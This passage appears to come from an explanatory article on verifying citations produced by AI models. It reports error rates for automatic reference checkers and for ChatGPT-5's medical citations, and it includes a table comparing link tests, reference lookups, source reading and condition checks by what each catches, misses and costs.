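The same researchers then tried an automatic checker based on Chain-of-Verification on 270 references that experts had judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. These results are much better than those Kim and colleagues report for single models, but nearly a quarter of the references were faulty and all came from one field. If only 2% of references were faulty, the formula above suggests that about 58% of the flags would be right.

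A citation can have correct details without supporting the answer. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of citations had fully correct details in answers to questions about bone and joint treatment. The study calls this an upper bound on the model's reliability because it did not test whether the cited papers were relevant or supported the recommendations. Small slips counted as errors, so some of the other citations may still lead a reader to a useful paper.

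### What each check costs

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the link | Dead and invented addresses | Working pages that don't support the claim | A web request per link, plus any rounds of correction |
| Look up the reference | Invented papers and wrong details | Real papers that don't support the claim | Database queries and human review of false alarms |
| Read the source | Claims the source doesn't support | Mistakes in the source itself | Full text and at least one model call per claim |
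| Check each condition in a question | Answers that meet only some conditions | Questions that no attempt answered correctly | About four times the cost of one attempt |

Checks that take little compute are worth running first. Ordinary code can test hundreds of links without calling a model, and a model then doesn't need to look for pages that don't exist. Different errors also need different checks. All the broken links from OpenAI's older search models were invented, so a link test could have caught most of the invented links. Checking GPT-5.2's unsupported claims about research papers requires reading the papers.

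None of the first three checks would detect an error in the source itself. If the county archive gave the wrong year for the opening of the Halvorsen Bridge, the link would work, the details would match and the page would support the claim. The model could find the mistake only by comparing the archive with an independent source, and there may not be one for an obscure bridge.
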